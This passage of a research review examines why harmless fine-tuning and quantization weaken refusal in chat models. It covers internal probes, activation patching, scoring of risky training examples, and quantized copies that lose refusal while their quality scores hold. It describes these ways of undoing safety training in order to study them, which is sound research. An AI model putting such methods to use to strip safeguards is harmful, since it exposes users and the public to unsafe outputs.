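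This doesn't follow, because the bottom examples may not have been low in conflict. Guo et al. ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful gradients, without subtracting their similarity to safe ones. He et al. had already found that this shortcut fails. Their bottom 100 gave 53.1%, more than their top 100. Once they included the safe answers, the bottom 100 gave only 3.8%. The outlier score doesn't measure conflict either, because it compares an example's gradient only with itself.

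The training recipe also damaged the released Llama model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing earns about 25%, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after full fine-tuning on 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, so the model lost much more than refusal. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is better evidence of a loss specific to safety, because 100 examples raised its rate of unsafe answers from 7.3% to 63.6% while its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%.

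### Does the output pathway break first?

Guo and colleagues give a geometric version of the disconnection hypothesis. They propose that safety training adds a narrow pathway near the output that turns the model's internal signals of harm into refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this pathway.

Their evidence comes from the Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its weights. For harmful requests paired with refusals, they computed the gradient g of the refusal's log-probability in each block of weights, and averaged the matrices g gᵀ. The largest eigenvalue λ of the result, which they call sharpness, indicates how much the worst possible weight change of small size α would disturb refusal:

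disturbance ≈ ½ λ α²

Before safety training, a single direction in each block accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity of refusal on average, compared with 27% for science questions, so refusal seems to depend on fewer directions. Safety training lowered λ about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised λ in the last layer's down-projection (the matrix through which the MLP writes to the residual stream) 11.2-fold for refusal and 1.2-fold for science questions.

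However, the rise in sharpness could be a result of lost refusal rather than its cause. When a model is almost certain to give a particular refusal, the gradient of that refusal's log-probability is close to zero, and it tends to grow as the refusal becomes less likely. A model just trained on refusals will therefore look flat, especially on requests from its own training set, as these were. After it stops refusing, it will look sharp again, whatever caused the change.

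In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues copied the internal state at the template's last token from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the original margin between refusal words and compliance words. Copying this state would restore nearly all of the margin wherever in the model the damage lay, because the scores for the next token depend only on that state and one final step. Copies at earlier layers are more informative, because the fine-tuned layers above them still have to process the restored state. These copies restored less of the margin, which is consistent with either damage near the output or damage that builds up gradually.

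Cao and colleagues also provide direct evidence against a pathway that breaks only in the last MLPs. They applied LoRA to the attention matrices alone, so no MLP weight changed, and refusal still weakened. In five of their eight models, the internal change at the template's last token was already visible by half the model's depth. Other evidence, including the recovery from ten safety examples, still supports disconnection in general, but the location Guo and colleagues propose is doubtful.

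### Learning not to refuse

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose a different mechanism in *Safety Offset Learning*. When a model is fine-tuned on good answers to harmless requests it used to refuse, it learns to answer them. This change may then carry over to harmful requests that were never in the data.

They tested this by inserting alarming keywords into ordinary Alpaca instructions and keeping the original answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused many of the altered instructions before training. After training, they counted how many of 520 AdvBench requests the model replied to without any refusal phrase.

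| Keywords added | Training prompts refused before fine-tuning | AdvBench replies without a refusal phrase after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random place | 33% | 11% |
| Two, at random places | 43% | 32% |
| Four, at random places | 91% | 69% |
| Four, at the start | 100% | 17% |
| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |

The last row uses the same keywords as the third, and the model initially refused about as often, yet almost nothing carried over. Wang, Hu and colleagues infer that the model must both initially refuse much of the training data and have no easy way to distinguish those prompts from others. It can learn to ignore the end of the prompt if the alarming words always come there, but if they can appear anywhere, it has to become less inclined to refuse in general. Each row is a single training run, so only the large differences are meaningful.

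A further experiment better isolated the effect of initial refusal. From 100 Alpaca examples, the researchers made four datasets with identical answers but differently worded instructions. The model initially refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the instructions in these datasets. After the same number of training steps on each, its harm scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03 out of 5, respectively. Forgetting cannot easily explain this increase, since only the wording of the instructions differed.

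But unlearned refusals probably explain little of the damage from ordinary data, because chat models rarely refuse ordinary instructions. When Wang, Hu and colleagues tested the 100 Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' selection method, the model refused only 2% of them before training. Training on them still raised its AdvBench harm score to 1.59, compared with 1.13 for plain Alpaca. Something else must account for that rise, and the obvious candidate is the format of the answers.

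The low score for plain Alpaca is puzzling because Cao and colleagues found at least 34% harmful compliance in the same Llama model after a shorter training run on Alpaca. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned version of the dataset, which may explain part of the gap, and their training settings may explain more of it.

### Scoring single examples

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, score every example in a dataset by where it pushes the weights. They first define two directions in weight space:

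danger direction = weights after training on harmful examples − original weights

safety direction = weights after preference training for safety − original weights

During harmless fine-tuning of three chat models, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Refusal did not always weaken at the same pace as this movement. In Qwen3-8B, most of the movement came early, before the model lost much of its safety. A model's weights can apparently drift somewhat before its behaviour changes much.

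An example's risk score is the component of its weight update along the danger direction minus the component along the safety direction, summed over all the adapted matrices. Wang, Zhang and colleagues first scale each update to the same magnitude, because otherwise examples with short answers get inflated scores. The method resembles the gradient ranking of He and colleagues, but its reference directions come from complete training runs instead of gradients at the starting point.

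To check the scores, they fine-tuned models on five subsets of 1,000 examples, ranked from riskiest to safest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, the shares of unsafe answers were 65.8%, 27.3%, 25.5%, 9.6% and 0.4%. The share fell at every step in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. With the gradient ranking of He and colleagues, it fell at every step in only one of six combinations, and with the outlier score of Guan and colleagues, it did so in none. For Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, the subset that the outlier score ranked safest led to the most unsafe answers, 25.8% compared with 2.9% for the subset it ranked riskiest. Both methods were designed to find a few very damaging examples, and they evidently don't rank the rest reliably.

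Computing the new scores requires first training a harmful version of the model. The scores also transfer imperfectly between models. When they were computed on Qwen3-8B, 28.0% of Llama-3.1's answers were still unsafe after training on the safest subset.

Even so, the 0.4% result is the best evidence against the claim that nearly any harmless examples will break refusal, at least under LoRA. It does not show whether the claim holds for full fine-tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried full fine-tuning only on Qwen3-8B, with a learning rate a tenth of the one Guo and colleagues used. Even the riskiest subset then produced only 10.7% unsafe answers. A direct test would use the lowest-scoring examples for full fine-tuning at the higher learning rate. If refusal still collapsed, the size of the weight changes would matter more than the choice of data.

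## What fine-tuning does to the internal separation

Cao and colleagues ran the most thorough test of the erasure and disconnection hypotheses, on 138 models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data.

They used LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Ministral, Gemma and OLMo families. They trained each model separately on Alpaca, Dolly, Code-Alpaca, GSM8K and MedQA, with three random seeds per dataset, which gave 105 fine-tuned models. The same recipe gave 15 more from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only part of its weights for each token. Full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca gave the last 18. Every run was short, with 200 steps and 1,600 examples.

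Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 models, which the researchers counted as having weakened refusal. The other 54 serve as a comparison group. Any training changes a model's internal states, so a change that appears equally in both groups cannot explain why refusal weakened in only one of them.

The researchers fitted two linear probes in every layer of each original model, one at the request's last token and one at the template's last token. They then applied these probes, without refitting them, to every fine-tuned version. The retention figures below are medians over the layers between 50% and 95% of the model's depth.

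### At the request's last token

Here the frozen probes worked as well after fine-tuning as before. AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. One version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning, but its retention was 1.03. The original thresholds still classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly.

Retention at this token was almost unrelated to how much refusal had weakened. The rank correlation was 0.16, on a scale where 1 means the two always rise together and −1 means one always falls as the other rises.

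In models with weakened refusal, a request's internal state at this token moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the centres of the harmful and harmless groups. In one fully fine-tuned Llama model, it moved by 1.5 times that distance. In models where refusal held, the median was 0.31. A frozen probe can still separate the two groups if the movement is perpendicular to the probe's direction, or if both groups move along that direction together.

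### At the template's last token

At the last token before the answer, median retention was 0.38 in runs where refusal weakened and 0.87 in runs where it held. The table gives the range for each model and lists harmful compliance after fine-tuning only for the runs that weakened refusal.

| Model | Retention at template, refusal held | Retention at template, refusal weakened | Retention at request | Compliance before | Compliance after |
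|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89–1.02 | 0.27–0.34 | 1.00–1.06 | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.62–0.89 | 0.44–0.53 | 1.01–1.03 | 3.1% | 23–34% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.69–0.96 | 0.44–0.49 | 1.00–1.07 | 24.3% | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.42–0.94 | 0.33–0.37 | 1.03–1.13 | 7.3% | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.46–0.93 | 0.20–0.45 | 0.97–1.04 | 1.0% | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51–0.85 | 0.35–0.49 | 0.97–1.01 | 1.4% | 13–36% |
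| Qwen3-32B | 0.88–0.99 | 0.57–0.76 | 1.00–1.02 | 2.1% | 13–22% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.78–0.91 | 0.41–0.50 | 1.00–1.04 | 0.7% | 11–22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | none | 0.23–0.26 | 0.98–1.05 | 0.7% | 54–84% |
| Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning | none | 0.32–0.41 | 1.02–1.07 | 3.1% | 41–71% |

Within each of the eight models, every run that weakened refusal retained less separation at this token than every run that did not. The margin is sometimes tiny, as in OLMo-2-13B (0.45 against 0.46), because the 10-point cutoff for weakened refusal falls between runs that are nearly alike. The rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance is more informative. It was −0.87 across all 138 models and ranged from −0.69 to −0.93 within single models.

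Fine-tuning on GSM8K hardly affected the other models but weakened refusal in OLMo-2-13B. Those OLMo runs had the lowest retention of any LoRA runs, 0.20 to 0.23. Retention therefore tracks the change in refusal rather than the training dataset. But the same retention can correspond to different changes in compliance in different models. In Qwen3-32B, compliance rose by 11 to 20 points while retention was still 0.57 to 0.76. In five Gemma runs, compliance rose by at most 8 points, but retention was only 0.42 to 0.50.

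At this token, the scores of harmful requests drifted towards those of harmless requests, which did not change. In models with weakened refusal, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at the original threshold, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. They flagged no harmless requests and still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC of at least 0.981.

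Fine-tuning inevitably causes some change at the template's last token, because it trains the model on answers and the model computes the first token of each answer from the state there. The frozen probe for request length measures the general disturbance. Its retention at that token was 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where it weakened, so training also disrupted unrelated information, and more so where refusal weakened. But the difference between the groups was much larger for harm (0.87 and 0.38). In all eight models, the harm probe's retention was lower in every weakened run than in every other run. The length probe showed this pattern in only two.

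### The internal change comes early

Cao and colleagues also measured 40 of the LoRA runs, one seed for each model and dataset, partway through training. In the 22 runs that ended with weakened refusal, the medians were:

| Training steps | Retention at request | Retention at template | Rise in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 points |
| 25 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 9 points |
| 50 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 18 points |
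| 100 | 1.02 | 0.46 | 20 points |
| 200 | 1.02 | 0.45 | 22 points |

After 25 steps, or 200 examples, these runs had already lost most of the separation they would lose at the template's last token. Harmful compliance changed more slowly, and in 15 of the 22 runs it had risen by less than half of its eventual increase. In the 18 runs where refusal held, median retention was 0.84 after 25 steps and 0.83 at the end.

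A single process could explain the lag. The models were set to always pick the highest-scoring token, so a refusal could lose much of its lead over a compliant answer before any output changed. The early drop wasn't universal, since retention in Qwen3-32B and the mixture-of-experts model kept falling for longer.

### Which requests get through

If the drift at the template's last token is related to refusal, it should be largest for the requests that a model goes on to answer. To check this, the researchers placed each request on a scale where 0 is the original model's mean score for harmless requests and 1 is its mean score for harmful ones.

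In the fine-tuned models with weakened refusal, harmful requests had a median position of 0.39 at the template's last token when the models answered them and 0.62 when they refused. A few tokens earlier, at the request's last token, the answered requests were still at 0.95, just as harmful by the probe's measure as before fine-tuning.

The frozen probe's scores on the fine-tuned models' states distinguished the harmful requests those models answered from the ones they refused, with a median AUROC of 0.70 to 0.96 depending on the model. Its scores on the original models' states did so with a median AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.68, so the answered requests were not mainly ones the probe had scored as borderline in the original models.

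Training Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca affected its scores for three requests differently at the template's last token. The score for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered the request. The score for a request about stealing personal information for fraud rose only from 0.97 to 0.99, and the model refused. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its stock refusal. The score at this token is evidently related to the chance of refusal but does not determine it. At the request's last token, all three scores rose slightly.

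### Other probes and other requests

The contrast between the two tokens could depend on the type of probe or on the test requests. The table gives median retention under several variations.

| Measurement | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal held | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refit linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
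| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Pairs of equal length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| XSTest safe and unsafe prompts | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Requests from unseen sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |

At the template's last token, fitting a new linear probe on the modified model raised median retention from 0.38 to 0.67. Roughly half of the apparent loss was therefore information that had moved to a different direction, and the new probe could not recover the rest.

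The researchers repeated the measurement with plain differences of means. Along the refusal direction, taken at the template's last token, median retention was 0.43 where refusal weakened. Along the harmfulness direction, it was 1.01, in line with what Zhao and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on harmful instructions.

The results are weaker on prompts from unseen sources, for which Cao and colleagues used harmful requests from StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench and ordinary ones from No Robots and OpenAssistant. In models with weakened refusal, retention was 0.84 at the request's last token but only 0.46 at the template's last token. AUROC at the request was already imperfect and fell by up to 0.07. The near-perfect figures for familiar sources therefore overstate how much of the separation survives.

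XSTest controls for wording better because it pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that look similar. Retention there was 0.96 at the request's last token, which suggests that the surviving signal reflects more than differences in style between datasets. Retention varied, though, and was only 0.80 for Ministral-8B in the runs that weakened its refusal.

The link with refusal was also weaker on these prompts. In Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, runs that weakened refusal retained slightly more separation at the template's last token than runs that did not, possibly because the researchers measured compliance on AdvBench and HarmBench, and refusal of XSTest's unsafe prompts may have weakened less.

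The same LoRA recipe was also run on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Retention at the request's last token was 1.01 to 1.04. At the template's last token, it was 0.60 to 0.70 after training on Alpaca, Dolly or Code-Alpaca. These runs cannot show how the drop relates to refusal, because the model nearly stopped writing out its reasoning after training and its answers were no longer comparable.

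The study covers only short supervised training on five English datasets. Longer runs, reinforcement learning and models above 32 billion parameters could behave differently. The study is also correlational and did not test whether changing an internal state would restore refusal, so the drift at the template's last token could cause the lost refusals or merely accompany them.

### Reports that the separation is lost

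Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Q-realign*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on Alpaca, with and without harmful examples mixed in, and concluded that fine-tuning blurs the separation between harmful and harmless inputs. They therefore designed a repair that pushes the two groups apart again during quantization.

They averaged each input's states over its tokens and computed, for every layer,

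S = distance between the two group means / average distance of a state from its own group's mean

S fell in most layers after fine-tuning, and fell further when 5% of the training examples were harmful.

The choice of tokens or layers doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. When Cao and colleagues averaged states over the request's tokens, their frozen probes still retained 0.90 to 1.02 of the separation, and both studies covered the middle and deep layers. Refitting doesn't explain it either, because S uses each model's own group means, as a refit probe would, and refit probes at the request's last token showed no loss.

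The metric is a more likely explanation. Only spread along a probe's own direction affects the probe, but the denominator of S includes spread in every direction. Suppose the states have 4,096 dimensions, the group means are 10 apart, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A typical state is then about 64 from its group's mean, so S is 10/64, or 0.16, and d′ along the line between the means is 10. If fine-tuning raises the standard deviation to 1.5 in every direction except that line, the typical distance becomes 96 and S drops to 0.10, but d′ is still 10 and a probe along that line works as well as before.

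The results in *Q-realign* give some support to this reading. After training on Alpaca alone, the harmful and harmless states moved closer together and partly overlapped in a two-dimensional plot, but the model gave harmful answers to only 3.07% of harmful requests. S can apparently fall while refusal stays almost intact. Overlap in two dimensions is also only weak evidence of overlap in the thousands of dimensions the plot leaves out.

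When 5% of the training examples were harmful, the rate of harmful answers rose to 40.38%, but Cao and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data. Tan and colleagues also replaced Llama's chat template with a plain instruction format, which might have affected the model's internal states. Computing both S and a frozen probe's d′ on the same models would show how much the results depend on the metric.

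Their other measurement agrees with the results at the template's last token. They sent states from intermediate layers straight to the model's final step, which turns a state into next-token scores, and counted the outputs that contained refusal phrases. In the original model, nearly all harmful requests produced refusals from about layer 20 of 32 onward. After training with 5% harmful examples, fewer than 20% produced refusals even at layer 30. This measures the tendency to refuse, so the drop doesn't show that the model had stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

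*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) claims that after fine-tuning, audio models still detect harmful content but stop refusing it, whereas fine-tuning a text model overwrites both detection and refusal. It cites Qi and colleagues and He and colleagues for the second part, but neither paper measured whether a fine-tuned model's states still separated harmful from harmless requests. The 138 models of Cao and colleagues are direct evidence against the claim about text models.

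Roh and colleagues also did not measure detection in the audio models. They gave each original model 520 spoken AdvBench requests and recorded its internal state at the last input token. They then subtracted the mean state for the requests it answered from the mean state for those it refused. All 520 requests were harmful, so the resulting direction cannot show whether the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The original Qwen2.5-Omni answered only one request, so its mean for answered requests was based on a single state.

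The direction does seem to capture refusal. In Audio Flamingo 3, the mean projection onto it at layer 26 fell from about 186 to between 8 and 34 in two fine-tuned versions that answered 32% and 20% of the requests. But Roh and colleagues' main reason for inferring that detection survives is that training left the audio encoder frozen. The encoder only turns sound into input for the language model, so freezing it does not establish that the language model still recognises harm.

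The paper's test of a system prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests provides better support. The prompt reduced harmful answers on AdvBench from 24% to zero in Audio Flamingo 3 and from 66% to zero in Kimi-Audio. This suggests the models could still recognise harmful requests. However, the paper reports the test only for harmful requests, so the prompt may have made the models refuse harmless ones too.

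### Training on a few harmful examples

Training on deliberately harmful data is a more severe test of the separation. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* used LoRA to train six chat models on up to 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. With 100 examples, the models went from refusing at least 91% of AdvBench requests to refusing at most 6%.

The researchers fitted probes on the original models at the last input token, at four depths, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. Across 72 measurements (four depths, six models and three seeds), AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995. But with the original thresholds, accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance on this balanced set, to 95%, and was at most 60% in 49 of the 72 cases.

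The lower AUROCs partly reflect harder test prompts. Both the harmful and the harmless prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, which makes differences in style less useful to a probe. A classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.834 to 0.846 on these prompts, compared with 0.992 when separating AdvBench from Alpaca. The frozen probes beat the word classifier in 67 of the 72 cases, so in most of the models the internal states still carried information beyond vocabulary.

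However, the researchers had fitted these probes on the same prompts they then gave to the fine-tuned models, which favours the probes. On new prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROC was 0.824 to 0.942, compared with 0.813 for the word classifier. Some separation did remain at this token, but in the worst cases the probes were scarcely better than counting words.

The researchers then fitted new probes inside three base models with no safety training. AUROC was 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the chat models made from them. Safety training had added only 0.026 to 0.043, so a fine-tuned model could lose everything it contributed to the separation and still have an AUROC above 0.9.

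This control makes it less surprising that the separation survives at the request's last token, because fine-tuning on 1,600 everyday examples is unlikely to erase what a model learned in pretraining.

### What restoring the original state shows about the cause

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* also describes an intervention in which the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned models on identical tokens. At one chosen layer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's states with the original model's for every token of the prompt and answer. The fine-tuned layers above then processed the restored states.

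In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, restoring the states at layer 12 left refusal at 0–5%. Restoring them at layer 15 raised it to 77–91%, and at layer 18 to 90–93%, close to the original model's 92–96%. All six models showed a similar jump, at an average depth that ranged from 47% of the way through the layers in Tulu-3-8B to 81% in Yi-1.5-9B.

Inserting a large internal state from elsewhere might disrupt a harmful answer whatever that state encoded, so the researchers varied its source. At layer 18 of Llama, the model refused 90–95% of the time with the original model's state for the same prompt, 47–55% with its state for another harmful prompt, and 0–7% with its state for a harmless prompt. The effect therefore depended on what the state encoded. By layer 27, the state from another harmful prompt worked as well as the one from the same prompt, while the state from a harmless prompt had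 no effect. In the late layers, the state seems to carry a general tendency to refuse that no longer depends much on the particular request.

These results are causal evidence that the fine-tuned upper layers could still produce refusals when given the right input. In these models, the changes below the jump are enough to explain why the upper layers received the wrong input after fine-tuning. This counts against Guo and colleagues' proposal that the failure lies in a pathway near the output, at least as a general account.

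The two patching experiments may have produced different results because they restored different numbers of tokens. Guo and colleagues copied only the state at the template's last token, and copies into earlier layers restored less. Attention in the later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's states for all the other tokens. Restoring every token, as the other experiment did, removes that influence. Guo and colleagues also trained their model differently, using harmless examples and full fine-tuning.

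Restoring a whole state doesn't show which part of it mattered. The drift that Cao and colleagues found along the refusal direction is an obvious candidate, so the researchers tested whether adding that direction back would repair their models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting brought refusal to only 37%. In a Qwen model, refusal reached 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless prompts.

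They also restored only the single direction along which the original and fine-tuned states differed most. In OLMo-2-13B, this worked nearly as well as restoring the whole state at one layer (82% refusal against 93%) and equally well at another (100% for both). In Yi-1.5-9B, restoring the single direction produced 17% refusal, against 85% for the whole state. In Llama, it produced at most 35%, against 90–95%. These figures come from four training runs, so the differences between models are tentative. Still, the Llama results suggest that a smaller gap along one direction can accompany lost refusal without being its whole cause.

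We would learn more about ordinary modified models by applying the same intervention to harmless fine-tunes. One could restore the states of all tokens, then only those of the request, then only those of the template. Comparing the results would show where a request that the model still recognises as harmful stops leading to a refusal.

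## Quantization and pruning

Some quantized or pruned models refuse far less than the original, and a few refuse more. Neither method trains the model to give new answers, which is how fine-tuning could weaken refusal.

### Rounding error as a change to the weights

If E is what rounding adds to a weight matrix W, the quantized layer computes

y = (W + E)x = Wx + Ex

The same weights in the same format always produce the same error, E, and this error isn't negligible. In two models with three billion parameters, Kaya found that the error in a default 4-bit copy was typically about 9% as large as the matrix it changed.

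Quantization methods handle this error differently. The simplest, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest allowed value independently of the others. GPTQ runs sample text through the model and rounds a weight matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns to cancel part of the error in the layer's output. AWQ uses sample text to find the input channels that matter most (the blog tianpan.co, 2026). It multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor when the model runs. With a factor of 2 and steps of 0.05, the largest possible error on such a weight falls from 0.025 to 0.0125, provided the range of its group doesn't grow.

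GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on laptops. It supports several precisions, with names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit gives the approximate number of bits per weight. Some of these formats use more bits for the more sensitive matrices. Kaya's Q4_K_M copies averaged 5.00 bits per weight.

Two 4-bit quantizations of the same model can change it in largely unrelated ways. Kaya compared the quantization errors matrix by matrix and found a median cosine similarity of 0.31 to 0.32 between GPTQ and round-to-nearest. For MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, the similarity with round-to-nearest was 0.07 to 0.11.

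Different errors can still hurt the same inputs. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on web text and found an average correlation of 0.82 between the damage two methods did to individual texts. Some texts are apparently fragile under any of these methods. If refusal were fragile in the same way, any rounding error of a given size should weaken it, and the choice of method would hardly matter.

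### Refusal can fall while quality holds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests whether good answers from a quantized model indicate that it is still safe. It covers 51 combinations of model and format: six models with one to seven billion parameters, in up to seven GGUF precisions each, plus five AWQ and six GPTQ copies.

Kadadekar compared each copy with the 16-bit model or, if there wasn't one, the most precise version available. Kadadekar called a copy a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal of harmful AdvBench requests fell by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition. The quality column below shows the change in BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer.

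| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

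This list includes seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies but only two of the 34 compressed GGUF copies, both below 4 bits. All nine would have passed a check of quality scores alone.

Rounding alone may not explain the largest falls in refusal. It is unlikely to make a small model much better, so a gain of 8 points suggests that the answers changed in style or length. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in one program and produced the AWQ and GPTQ copies with others. If a copy and its baseline ran in different software, a difference such as a changed chat template could lower refusal even if rounding had no effect.

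The results also depend on how refusals are counted. Matching refusal phrases and using a judge model gave refusal rates up to 65 percentage points apart for the same copy. By the judge's labels, the refusal rates of the Q3_K_S copies changed by at most 8.2 points, which would take Llama-3.2-1B's 3-bit copy off the list. The largest changes among the AWQ and GPTQ copies were still above 50 points. Claude Sonnet 4, as a second judge, relabelled 11,470 answers and agreed with the first judge on 89.9% of them. Kadadekar reports that the second judge's labels did not change the classification of any dangerous copy.

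Kadadekar also compared each quality measure with each safety measure, making 36 pairs. In every pair, the two measures rose together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. This is not very striking, because two unrelated measures would show such a mix across six models 31 times out of 32, but it is what we would expect if quality scores carried no information about safety.

### The dangerous copies looked normal inside

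Kadadekar compared the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies with their 16-bit originals to see whether internal measurements could identify the dangerous copies. The cosine similarity between each copy's refusal direction and the original's was above 0.97, including for the Llama-3.2-1B copy whose refusal rate had fallen by 68 points.

Another measurement covered "safety-associated" neurons, the 5% in each examined layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization error in these neurons was 1.39 times as large as in the others, a difference far too consistent to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in dangerous copies as in the rest, so it couldn't be used to identify the dangerous ones. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token or in its general confidence were no more useful. A screen based on the wording of refusals did better than any of the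 internal measurements.

This comparison had little chance of finding a good predictor, because nine of the 11 copies failed Kadadekar's criteria and only two were acceptable. The high cosines are still informative, because a single copy that keeps its refusal direction but loses most of its refusals is enough to show that an intact direction doesn't guarantee refusal.

### An 8-bit control and two opposite shifts

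Kaya's study is smaller but better controlled. It covers three chat models with three to four billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B). Kaya gave each original and its compressed copy the same prompts and examined the prompts where only one produced a harmful answer. If rounding disturbs answers at random, these cases should split about evenly between the two. Kaya called the net difference in the rates of harmful answers "shift" and the share of prompts with different results "churn".

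An 8-bit copy served as a control. It assigned almost the same probabilities to ordinary text as the original, yet only 7% to 35% of its answers matched the original's word for word, depending on the model. The harm label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates shifted by only −1.2 to +0.7 points. These models always picked the highest-scoring token, so a slight change in the scores could alter one early word and everything after it. A changed answer to one prompt is therefore not evidence that quantization weakened refusal.

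Kaya then tested the 4-bit copies in two situations. In the forced start, the answer to each of 562 harmful requests began with eight tokens of compliance taken from an abliterated copy of the same model. The original Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 18.0% of requests, and its 4-bit copy did so on 24.2%. The 4-bit copy alone did so on 68 requests, and the original alone on 33. The churn is (68 + 33)/562, or 18.0%, and the shift is (68 − 33)/562, or +6.2 points. The other two models showed no significant shift.

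In the free start, the model wrote its own opening words in response to 400 jailbreak prompts. Here Llama-3.2-3B shifted in the opposite direction. In its original form it complied with 45.0% of the prompts, and at 4 bits with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points before rounding. Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant shift. Qwen3-4B had become 10 points more compliant on an earlier set of 200 prompts, but on the 400 new ones the increase was 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

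The Llama copy refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. It refused plainly worded safe requests about as often as before.

General loss of ability doesn't explain the shifts either. Kaya measured how much probability each copy assigned to the original's harmless answers. Llama lost the least of the three models at 4 bits by this measure, but had the largest shift. MXFP4 did more damage to all three models than any other format tested, but left Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour in the forced start unchanged.

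The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. Kaya labelled 800 answers by hand without seeing which copy had written them, and estimated the shift at +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge model's ratings often differed from these labels. For Qwen2.5-3B, it rated 21.1% of forced-start answers as harmful, compared with 38.3% by the human labels. Much of this gap came from the limit of 128 tokens per answer, which cut many answers off just as the model began to comply. The judge tended not to count those as harmful. Both the human labels and the judge's ratings show that Qwen became more compliant, but only one person did the labelling. The Llama result has not been checked against human labels, although a second model, Llama Guard, also showed a drop, of 7.2 points.

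### Would any error of the same size do the same?

Kaya tested whether refusal is so delicate that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would shift a given model's harmful compliance in the same direction. The test used full-precision models with artificial errors added to their weights. Some had the real rounding error with its sign reversed, and others had it scaled to half or twice its size. Three had the real error's values shuffled within each small group of weights, and three had random noise of the same overall size. The table gives the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, alongside results for other real quantization formats.

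| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error, reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
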